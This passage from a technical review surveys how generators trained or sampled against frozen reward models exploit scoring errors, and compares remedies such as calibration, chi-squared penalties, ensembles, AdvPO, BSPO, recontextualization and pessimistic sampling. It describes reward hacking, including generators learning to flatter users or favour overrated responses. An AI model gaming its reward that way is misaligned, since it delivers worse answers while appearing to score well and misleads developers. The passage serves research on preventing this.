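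Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile for p because an average estimate would leave too few samples for many questions. They prove that the chance of success is then at least about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%, if the quantile holds on new questions. The proof also assumes that there is no cap on the number of samples, that the calibration questions resemble the new ones, and that the reward model always picks a correct answer if there is one. AIME questions don't resemble the calibration questions, and no real reward model always picks correctly.

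They tested the rule with a cap of 64 samples.

| Generator and test | One sample | 64 samples | Budget from original scores | Budget from calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (2% of samples) | 46.2% (64% of samples) |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2% of samples) | 85.7% (31% of samples) |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (2% of samples) | 18.0% (96% of samples) |

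The original scores were so high that the rule almost always stopped after one sample. With calibrated scores, it kept most of the benefit of 64 samples on MATH-500 while using far fewer, and it drew about four times as many samples for the hardest level as for the easiest. On AIME, it reduced sampling by only 4% because nearly every question needed the maximum number of samples. Accuracy still fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, which is surprising for such a small reduction, but the drop amounts to about five of the 60 questions and may be partly chance.

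Ma and colleagues use the whole predicted distribution instead of one quantile. Suppose the success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and a developer's target is a 90% chance of at least one correct sample. Using the average of 0.5, the developer would draw 4 samples, which would probably all be wrong if the true value is 0.1. Averaging the chance of failure over both possibilities gives 16 samples, while using 0.1 alone gives 22. In their tests, accuracy rose steadily as this rule allowed more samples. With the original scores, changing the target barely changed the number of samples or the accuracy.

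### Calibrating on other models' answers

Labelling thousands of completions for each new generator is expensive, so it matters whether a calibration made with other generators' answers still holds for a new one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this during reinforcement learning. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI and tested the company's own reward model. They used one small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, in mathematics only, with a single training run for each reward.

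Their reward model, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, takes a problem and a response and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze the fitted parameters at a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. This scaling is almost purely a downward shift. It turns a raw output of 0.8 into 0.71, and 0.5 into 0.36.

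Over 25,600 answers that the generator wrote during training, the reward model's calibration error was 0.074. For comparison, FuturixAI used the same 27-billion-parameter language model as an ordinary judge, reading its probability for each option's letter and fitting Platt scaling to the same labels. The judge's error was 0.141. Both sets of scores had the same rescaling, so the comparison measures the benefit of FuturixAI's specially trained output. The reward model's scores stayed slightly too low throughout, at 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and there was no sign that the generator was learning to exploit the reward model.

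Training raised the generator's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training on the answer key (76.9%) and well above training on random rewards (72.8%). Training on the ordinary judge's rewards gave 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a generator on their model's raw scores, so the gain can't be credited to calibration. Raw scores from a strong judge might have improved a much smaller generator just as much.

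The calibration failed when training used only the 1,758 problems that the generator mostly got wrong. The average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, a difference that could also be due to chance.

A change in the share of correct answers probably explains much of this. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If correct and wrong answers keep the same typical scores but correct ones become rarer, a given score should imply a lower probability of correctness. A drop from 36% to 17% correct multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.36, so an output of 0.5 should become 0.27. On an easier mix, scores should be too low, as they were on the full training set, where the generator solved most problems. A developer could correct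 for this by changing b alone. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers, but they have not tested this on hard mathematics. On programming problems, 100 new labels lowered the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

Whether a calibration transfers also depends on the reward model. A calibration fitted on mathematics lowered the error of FuturixAI's model on each of four other subjects, but it raised the ordinary judge's error on all four compared with no calibration. On instruction following, the judge's error rose from 0.199 to 0.300.

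### Errors that rescaling leaves in place

Platt scaling with a positive a and rank calibration never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a plain correct answer scores 1.0 and an elaborate wrong one scores 1.4. For any non-decreasing function f, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by

exp((f(1.4) − f(1.0))/β),

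which is never less than 1. The most that f can do is to treat the two scores as equal, and then the generator also learns nothing from pairs that the reward model ranks correctly in that range. A strictly increasing f leaves the choices of best-of-n unchanged.

Rescaling can still change how much harm a wrong ranking does. Rank calibration limits the damage from huge errors but can increase the damage from small ones. In the earlier example with 1% overrated responses, it changes their score from 0.8 to 0.995 and the others' from 0.6 to 0.495, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. At β = 0.1, the overrated responses would make up 7% of the optimal policy's output with raw scores and 60% with percentiles. A developer would normally choose a new β for the new scale, which would reduce the difference. If the overrated responses had scored 100 instead of 0.8, their percentiles would be the same,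 so they would still make up 60% of the output at β = 0.1, compared with almost all of it with raw scores.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that calibration preserves the order of responses to a prompt, so percentiles alone can't correct a reward model's rankings. Yet in one of their experiments, calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. The researchers added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the models on pairs in which the worse response had the phrase. The improvement must have another cause, perhaps a difference in how they trained the calibrated models.

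Quantile regression and conditional transport could in principle reverse the original score's ranking of two answers, because they use the hidden states as well as the score. But in best-of-n tests, both groups used the new estimates only to decide how many samples to draw, and chose the final answer by the original score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't give useful estimates when the reward model's signal is unreliable.

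The labels collected for calibration can also show how often the ranking is wrong. When exactly one of the eight answers in a training group was correct, FuturixAI's reward model gave it the highest score 59% of the time, and the ordinary judge did so 52% of the time. Refitting a and b would not change either figure.

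## Limiting how far training moves the generator

Rescaling doesn't correct a reward model's wrong rankings, so training can still move the generator towards responses that the reward model overrates. Developers restrain this movement by adding a penalty or a limit to the training objective. Some of these constraints need only the frozen reward model and the reference model. Others need the reward model's training data, additional reward models or an extra output layer, none of which may be available to a team that downloaded a finished reward model.

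### The weakness of the KL penalty

The standard constraint, the KL penalty, requires only the reference model. If the reward model scores one kind of response 0.2 too high and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.05, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of that kind by e⁴, or about 55. If such responses make up 1% of the reference model's output, they make up 36% of the optimal policy's. The average score rises by 0.069, while the penalty, β times a KL divergence of 0.99, is only 0.050.

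The penalty is mild because it grows with the logarithm of the change in a response's probability. Each time the policy writes a response that has become 10 times as common, the penalty is 2.3β. For a response that has become 1,000 times as common, it is only 6.9β. Raising β to 0.28 would keep the overscored responses to 2% of the output, but it would equally limit truly better responses with the same score advantage.

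Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) observed this trade-off in small open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter generator with PPO against a single reward model fitted to these labels, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which significantly reduced the gold reward.

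The KL penalty also measures distance from the reference model, not from the reward model's training data. This makes little difference if the reference model wrote the responses that annotators compared. With a new generator, the reference model's own outputs can be unlike the texts the reward model was trained on, and the penalty then keeps the generator close to those outputs.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

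Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak and propose penalising chi-squared divergence, the quantity that sets the constant in the coverage bound. Let w be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The objective

E[r(x, y)] − (β/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

has the optimum

w = 1 + (r − r̄)/β,

where r̄ is the reference model's average score for the prompt. (This holds as long as no response scores so low that w would be negative, and the factor of one half makes the penalty match KL for small changes.) The probability of a response now rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. In the example above, the overscored responses would grow from 1% of the output to 5%, compared with 36% under the KL penalty. With an overscore of 0.5, they would reach 11% under chi-squared and 99.6%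 under KL.

The penalty needs only the reference model's probabilities, but w can be enormous for long texts, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

Huang and colleagues avoid this sampling problem by building the penalty into direct preference optimisation. They combine chi-squared with KL because chi-squared alone lacks some mathematical properties that the derivation needs. Setting the derivative of the combined objective to zero gives a reward of β(w + log w), plus a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation uses β log w instead, so the change takes one line of code. The resulting method, χPO, learns from preference pairs and has no separate reward model to freeze, but Huang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF with a chi-squared penalty can achieve the same kind of guarantee.

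Under that guarantee, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without such a penalty, it can depend on the worst-covered policy that training might reach. With the penalty, the trained generator is also never much worse than the reference model. The theory assumes that the reference model wrote the labelled responses, so it doesn't directly apply to a reward model built for another generator.

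Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared by another route that doesn't depend on how the reward model was made. They assume only that its scores and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference model. A simplified version for single responses takes three steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages. The score then equals ρ times the true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder with standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

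true gain ≥ (score gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the average score by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true quality rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so true quality may have fallen. In raw score units, the penalty strength is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the same value. A developer can estimate ρ by labelling some of the reference model's responses, or can tune the strength by trial and error.

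Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters. A slight change in steering, for example, can soon put a car in very different situations, and comparing individual actions would understate that difference. They estimate the divergence with an extra network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, this penalty led to higher true reward than the usual penalty based on actions. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often gave a higher true reward. They describe the work on χPO as primarily theoretical, so their own experiments are more direct evidence for using chi-squared with a fixed reward.

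### Penalising disagreement among reward models

A developer with several frozen reward models can treat their disagreement as a sign of error. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores

Suppose the reward models give response A scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.2, 1.9 and 0.1. B has the higher mean, at 1.2 against 1.0, but A has the higher minimum, at 0.9 against 0.1. A also has the higher mean after the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, at about 1.0 against 0.83.

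In PPO without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward, while a single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large. The ensembles helped even when the reward models were nearly as large as the generator.

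Taking the minimum score across several reward models can't detect a mistake they all share. If longer responses won in nearly every training pair, five models trained on those pairs would probably all favour length, and their agreement would be misleading. Reward models trained on different data might share fewer mistakes, but their scores may not be comparable, because Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 3 points lower than the others', its score will almost always be the minimum. A developer combining published reward models would first have to align their scales, perhaps by rank calibration.

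### Uncertainty from the reward model's own hidden states

Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory, so Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single model. Let e be the embedding of a prompt and response, which is the vector of values in the reward model's last hidden layer, and let φ be the weights of the scoring layer. They assume that the embeddings are good and that the errors come mainly from φ, which the preference data determine.

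Let M be the sum of eeᵀ over all the responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a new response is

b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the size of the confidence region. Suppose the embedding has just two features, and M is 100 for the first, 1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. A response with one unit of the common feature has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and a response with one unit of the rare feature has an uncertainty of b.

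Their method, AdvPO, trains the generator against the least favourable weights in the confidence region. It also subtracts the score of reference responses, which can be good human-written answers or outputs of the fine-tuned model. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The least favourable weights lower the average score advantage by exactly

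b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

and the KL penalty remains in the objective alongside this term.

AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, because g is an average. Suppose half the policy's responses are longer than the reference responses and half are shorter by the same amount. An error in the reward model's weight for length would overrate one half and underrate the other equally, so the errors cancel in the average. AdvPO therefore applies no penalty for these differences in length, whereas separate penalties would apply to both halves.

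The reward model's weights stay fixed, but the developer needs the texts of its preference data, though not the preference labels, to calculate M. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network, and the method can't detect errors in the embeddings. If a correct explanation and a wrong one have nearly the same embedding, more certainty about φ won't help distinguish them.

In a test with a larger gold reward model, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. It tracked this gap better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which used about as much memory as the single 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers then trained generators on reward models fitted to real human preferences and judged the responses using both GPT-4 and human labelling. The table compares AdvPO with five alternatives.

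| Alternative | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 49.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| Penalty from a three-model ensemble | 43.0% / 26.5% / 30.5% | 77% / 3% / 20% |
| Same uncertainty, applied to each response | 36.0% / 39.5% / 24.5% | 67% / 3% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 33.0% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

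On summaries, much of the gain seems to come from the reference responses. AdvPO beat PPO by 57 points, but beat PPO with the same reference responses by only 16. The percentages are whole numbers, so each row probably covers about 100 comparisons. If so, a 16-point lead could be chance. Averaging the uncertainty has clearer support, because on both tasks AdvPO beat the version that penalised each response separately. Zhang and colleagues did not test models of around 70 billion parameters.

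### Keeping to tokens that the training data support

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use the reward model's training data to decide which continuations are familiar. They train a language model to predict the next token in the responses that annotators compared. If it gives a token zero probability after the text so far, the token is unsupported, and so is any response that contains it. (A language model gives almost every token some probability, so in practice zero has to mean below a threshold.)

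Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), a method from Dai and colleagues, changes PPO's value function, which estimates the reward that the generator can expect from a partial response. BSPO leaves the training target for this estimate unchanged after a supported token and replaces it with the lowest possible value after an unsupported one. If an unsupported phrase leads to a response that the reward model scores very highly, ordinary PPO makes the phrase more likely, whereas BSPO treats it as the worst available choice. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the policy improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

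As in hidden-state regularisation, the token predictor is a second output layer trained together with the reward model's scoring layer. BSPO as tested therefore doesn't work with a reward model that is already frozen. A developer who has the training responses could probably train a separate token predictor without changing the reward model, but this would use more memory.

Dai and colleagues used a gold reward model built on Llama 3 8B to relabel 30,000 preference pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these pairs, then used each to train the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a ceiling on the score and two ensemble penalties using four reward models. Most of the alternatives overoptimised. With BSPO, both the proxy and the gold reward kept rising for all three proxy models, and the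 gold reward ended higher than with any other method. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than the KL penalty did with any coefficient tried.

The researchers also checked how the reward model ranked responses collected throughout training, with the initial generator's responses for comparison. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% when they were unsupported. In the earlier dispute over the cause of overoptimisation, this suggests that unfamiliar text matters more than lucky errors on ordinary text. If errors on familiar text were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen for supported responses too. The comparison isn't decisive, because unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the generator had also had more time to find overscored ones. An average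 over all supported responses could also hide large errors among the few with the highest scores.

Dai and colleagues note that a new prompt may have no supported response. BSPO does not address this case, which they leave to future work. They also point out that a gold model gives more consistent labels than people do, so the results may look cleaner than they would with human preferences.

### Ceilings, reshaped rewards and early stopping

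Capping the scores is a simpler constraint and rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but the cap has to suit β. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the KL-regularised optimum can still multiply the odds of a response by e²⁰, or about 485 million. At β = 0.2, the largest factor is about 148. The cap also does not correct moderate scoring errors that fall below it.

Constrained PPO, one of the methods that Dai and colleagues tested, puts a ceiling on the proxy reward. The developer finds by experiment the proxy reward at which true quality starts to fall, then trains the generator to stay below it. In their test, the proxy reward stayed near the ceiling, but the gold reward, which represents true quality, kept changing.

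The same result is a reason not to decide when to stop training by score alone. Early stopping is otherwise a simple substitute for a KL penalty, and the two had similar effects in experiments by Gao and colleagues. But to know when to stop, the developer needs a measure of true quality, such as fresh labels on a sample of responses from each saved copy of the generator. Without one, the developer might reuse a stopping point from an earlier run, which may be wrong for a new generator.

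Reward shaping adds a second term to the score. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) trains a small network on preference pairs from 64 auxiliary tasks and adds its output to a fixed reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%.

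Chu also claims that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The added term is a sum of differences between the values of successive partial responses. Without discounting, this sum reduces to the value of the complete response minus the value of the prompt. If all complete responses have the same value, the term is constant for each prompt and favours no response. If their values differ, the term acts as a second reward model and changes the optimum. The proof treats the complete response as independent of the policy, even though the policy generates it. The improvement may therefore come from the extra preference pairs. A shaping term that preserved the optimum could speed up training, but it couldn't correct a reward model whose optimum is wrong.

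Recontextualization, a technique from 2025, changes the prompts used in training, not the flawed reward. The generator first answers prompts that include an instruction discouraging a known exploit, such as flattering the user. The developer then trains it on those answers as if they had followed a prompt that permits the exploit. The reward model therefore reinforces fewer exploitative answers, and the generator learns to behave well even without being told to. The method requires no access to the reward model's data or weights. But the developer must be able to describe the exploit in advance, so the method offers little protection against errors that nobody has noticed.

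### Image generators as a second test

In image generation, the frozen reward models include PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, which predict which picture people will prefer, and a model that predicts an aesthetic rating. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used these models to measure overoptimisation without a gold reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward model and evaluated the pictures with another. If the training score rises while the other score falls or barely moves, the generator is probably exploiting peculiarities of the reward model it was trained on. The test is easy to run, but it misses mistakes that both reward models share.

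A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, but the reward model scores only the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues trained a small additional network, called a critic, to estimate a reward for each step, and updated the generator step by step. Periodically resetting the critic's active neurons reduced overoptimisation, while resetting the inactive ones increased it. They attribute this to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit what it learned early in training. On the cross-reward test, the resets worked better than a KL penalty. Making 100 updates per round instead of two in an older method raised its training score faster but worsened overoptimisation. Zhang and colleagues note that the older methods relied on early stopping, which scales badly because someone has to inspect the pictures.

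Later work traces some overoptimisation to the way training converts scores into updates. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of four pictures, one with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. After the division, both groups produce the same updates, although the small gaps in the second group may be noise. Rank calibration has the same drawback.

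The remedy does not divide by a separate standard deviation for each prompt. If d is a picture's score minus the group average, the picture's update is proportional to |d|^(1+γ), with the sign of d. With γ = 1, the top picture in the first group gets an update 100 times as large as the top picture in the second. The remedy then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall step size stable.

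This modification needs only the reward scores. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions, the modified method scored 0.67 with the 12-billion-parameter generator FLUX.1 Dev, compared with 0.54 for the unmodified method. With the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. The drawback is that small gaps between reward scores are sometimes real, and the generator will learn little from them. Sun and colleagues also list other recent approaches, including GARDO, which adapts the strength of its regularisation, and Pref-GRPO, which replaces scores with comparisons between pairs of pictures.

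Earlier methods for training single-step image generators applied the reward to the finished picture but measured divergence from the reference model on versions with added noise. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch weakens the constraint, because noise hides the differences between pictures. In one example, two kinds of output are equally common, and one has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 0. With a KL coefficient of 1, the proper optimum produces the rewarded kind about 73% of the time, but the mismatched objective can push this to 100%.

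Wu and colleagues instead work out the proper optimum at every noise level and train the generator to match it. Both the reward model and the reference model stay frozen, but the method needs gradients through the reward model, not just its scores. After longer training on PickScore, their generator scored 1.10 on ImageReward, which it had not trained on, compared with 1.01 for the best earlier one-step method. PickScore itself rose from 23.1 to 23.9. Since the ImageReward score was also higher, the gain probably isn't just exploitation of PickScore. Wu and colleagues claim the best balance between PickScore and image fidelity for the version with standard training, not for the longer run that produced these scores.

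### What a developer needs for each method

A team that has only the finished reward model can use some of these methods immediately. The others require material that the model's makers may not have released.

| Method | Needs besides the frozen reward model and the reference model | Usable with a reward model received as it is? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Nothing | Yes |
| Chi-squared penalty | Nothing for whole responses; an extra network for occupancy measures | Yes |
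| Score ceiling or early stopping | A measure of true quality to set the limit | Yes |
| Recontextualization | A description of the exploit | Yes |
| Super-linear updates | Nothing | Yes |
| Diffused reward | Gradients through the reward model | Yes, with its weights |
| Step-by-step critic with resets | The reward model's image encoder | Yes, with its weights |
| Disagreement penalty | Several reward models on a common scale | Only if others are available |
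| Learned reward shaping | Preference pairs from other tasks | Yes, with new data |
| AdvPO | The texts of the preference data, and reference responses | No, though its weights stay fixed |
| BSPO | The preference data and an extra output layer | No |

When the training data are missing, other text is not a good substitute for calculating AdvPO's matrix M or training BSPO's token predictor. The constraint would then keep the generator close to text that the reward model may never have learned to judge.

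### Better answers outside the data

Any constraint of this kind also holds back good responses. A new generator may be stronger than the models whose outputs annotators compared, and its best answers may be unlike any of theirs. Even chi-squared regularisation is guaranteed only to compete with the best policy that the data cover well. Penalising uncertainty too heavily can also prevent training from finding a good policy at all, according to the AdvPO paper.

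Constraints based on the reward model's training data can leave the generator more room than constraints on its distance from its starting point. BSPO, which requires each token to be a plausible continuation in that data, let the generator move further than was safe with a KL penalty. The generator can still produce responses that nobody has written before, such as a proof that combines familiar steps in a new order.

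Lifting the constraint would let the generator move beyond the supported region, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Suppose a developer uses the scores to choose between a better and a worse answer. With 76% accuracy, as on supported responses, the developer gets 52% of the improvement over random choice that perfect accuracy would give. With 58% accuracy, the developer gets only 16%. Optimisation would then favour responses that the reward model overrates, which could turn even this small gain into a loss. If the frozen reward model is the only source of feedback, the constraint therefore prevents little improvement that training could have reliably achieved. It prevents more on prompts with an answer key, a test program or fresh human labels, because developers can use these to identify good answers that the reward model has no basis for judging. They can loosen the constraint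 on those prompts and take the reward from the better source.

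## Selecting and steering outputs at generation time

A frozen reward model can also guide a generator without changing the generator's weights. For each prompt, the system uses the reward model's scores to choose among finished responses or to steer a response as it is generated. This can avoid a training run, but choosing by score still favours responses that the reward model overrates.

### How more samples expose more errors

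If a reward model badly overscores 1% of a generator's responses, at least one of these appears in 15% of draws of 16 responses and in 92% of draws of 256. Best-of-n then returns one of them because it has the highest score.

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward model scores these answers 1. Another 79% of its answers are wrong and score 0, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 2. Best-of-n returns a correct answer when its n samples include at least one correct answer and none that score 2, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

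| n | 1 | 4 | 14 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer returned | 20% | 57% | 83% | 53% | 8% |

Up to 14 samples, the better chance of drawing a correct answer outweighs the risk of drawing an overscored one, but beyond that the risk grows faster. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

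The coverage bound limits how fast the errors can grow. Best-of-n returns one of n sampled responses, so the ratio w of a response's new probability to its old one is at most n. Since w averages 1 over the generator's own responses, w² averages at most n, and the constant C is at most √n. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on those responses, the average score of the selected responses can differ from their average true reward by at most √n × ε.

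Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can lose nearly this much. They compare it with a better policy π*, whose coverage constant relative to the generator is C*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, the regret is at most a constant times

C*² log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε.

A larger n makes the draw more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*, but also gives the reward model's errors more influence. Even with the best n, the regret can be proportional to ε^(2/3). The researchers also prove that no sampling method can guarantee a regret below about C*ε/4. When ε is small, best-of-n's regret can be many times this bound. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 can give best-of-n a regret of 0.01, ten times the 0.001 that might be achievable.

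### Pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues close this gap with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It samples from the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty, which raises a response's probability in a straight line with its score. Responses below a cut-off c get no probability at all, so the weights are

w = max(0, (r − c)/β),

where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The method has four steps:

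1. Draw N responses from the generator and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c that makes the average of w over these responses equal to 1.
3. Divide each weight by the largest weight that any score could receive, which gives an acceptance probability between 0 and 1.
4. Go through the responses one at a time, accept each with its probability, and return the first one accepted.

The theoretical version of the method uses a fresh draw for the last step and returns one extra random response if it accepts none. In the experiments, the researchers reused the original draw. When testing different values of N, they fell back on best-of-n if the method accepted nothing.

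In the example above, setting β to 0.22 gives a cut-off of 0. The method then rejects every answer that scores 0 and accepts half of the correct answers and all of the overscored ones. It returns a correct answer 91% of the time, after an average of about nine draws. Raising N from 256 to 10,000 would not change this, whereas best-of-n would almost always return an overscored answer. But the share of correct answers falls to 76% at β = 0.05, and at β = 0.01 the method returns only overscored answers.

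The regret of pessimistic sampling is at most a constant times

C*ε + βC*² + ε²/β.

A large β makes the method too conservative to match π*, while a small β makes it rely too much on wrong scores. Setting β = ε/C* makes all three terms equal to C*ε, which matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. The guarantee holds for any N of at least about 1/β times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-regularised optimum in the same way could require about e^(1/β) draws, which is far more when β is small.

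Developers rarely know ε or C*, so they have to choose β by testing it on labelled responses. The guarantee is also weak when the reward model makes large errors on the generator's responses, which may happen if the reward model was built for a different generator.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with four reward models and several generators, using about 20,000 responses to each prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single response from Mistral-7B, so +100% means that accuracy doubled.

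| Test | Reward model | Pessimistic sampling | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | +4% | −12% |
| GSM8K | Gemma, 2 billion | +25% | +22% |
| GSM8K | Llama, 3 billion | +57% | +58% |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM, 8 billion | +53% | +64% |
| MATH | OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | +10% | −20% |
| MATH | Gemma, 2 billion | +46% | +47% |
| MATH | Llama, 3 billion | +130% | +133% |
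| MATH | ArmoRM, 8 billion | +91% | +102% |

Pessimistic sampling prevented the losses caused by the smallest reward model, but it gave up some of ArmoRM's benefit. On GSM8K, this shortfall is far larger than the standard errors of about 2 points. A very small β makes the method behave almost like best-of-n, so the β values tried were probably too large for ArmoRM.

The comparison also favors pessimistic sampling, because it uses the best β but a fixed n of 8,192. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n did about as well. The researchers suspect this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. A policy that samples evenly from the correct answers makes each more likely by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is then close to optimal. They expect pessimistic sampling to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer differences in quality, such as judging whole proofs,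 but have not tested this.

### Choosing n or the temperature before quality falls

Another remedy is to keep best-of-n and stop increasing n at the right point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It first converts each score into a percentile u among the generator's own responses. Let q(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the average quality of its output is the integral of q(u) times this density. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of that average is zero:

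∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. Increasing n slightly therefore moves probability from responses below that percentile to responses above it. At the solution, this shift no longer improves average quality. In the example, q(u) is 1 between the 79th and 99th percentiles and 0 elsewhere, and the solution is n = 14.

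The same idea works for soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to exp(u/T). A high temperature T makes the choice almost uniformly random, and a low one makes it almost identical to best-of-n. At the best temperature, the covariance between percentile and true quality is zero among the selected responses, so favouring high scores more strongly brings no benefit. In the example, a temperature of about 0.066 gives a correct answer 82% of the time when n is very large. This is about as good as ordinary best-of-n with the best value of n, but increasing n no longer causes harm.

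A third option, best-of-Poisson, makes the number of samples random. It draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then runs best-of-(k + 1). Given k, the chance that the selected percentile is below u is u^(k+1). Averaging over k gives u·e^(μ(u−1)), and the slope of this function is the density

(1 + μu) e^(μ(u−1)).

This is close to the exponential density of the KL-regularised optimum. When the two have the same average percentile, their KL divergences from the generator differ by at most 0.007. A developer can therefore approximate policies trained with different KL penalties by changing μ, without training any of them.

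HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both reward-model scores and true scores, but not the generator's probabilities. The true scores can come from a language-model judge or from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. Calibration needs to be done only once if the generator and the prompts stay the same, but a change in either can change q(u). The algorithm only finds a point where the slope is zero, which can be a trough instead of a peak, so a developer should check that quality is lower on both sides of it.

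In a synthetic test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the reward model's score except at the top of the range, where the true reward fell as the score rose. When the two differed only in the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved a 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n at about 50 samples and above. The test shows that the method works when the error has a known shape, but the researchers chose that shape.

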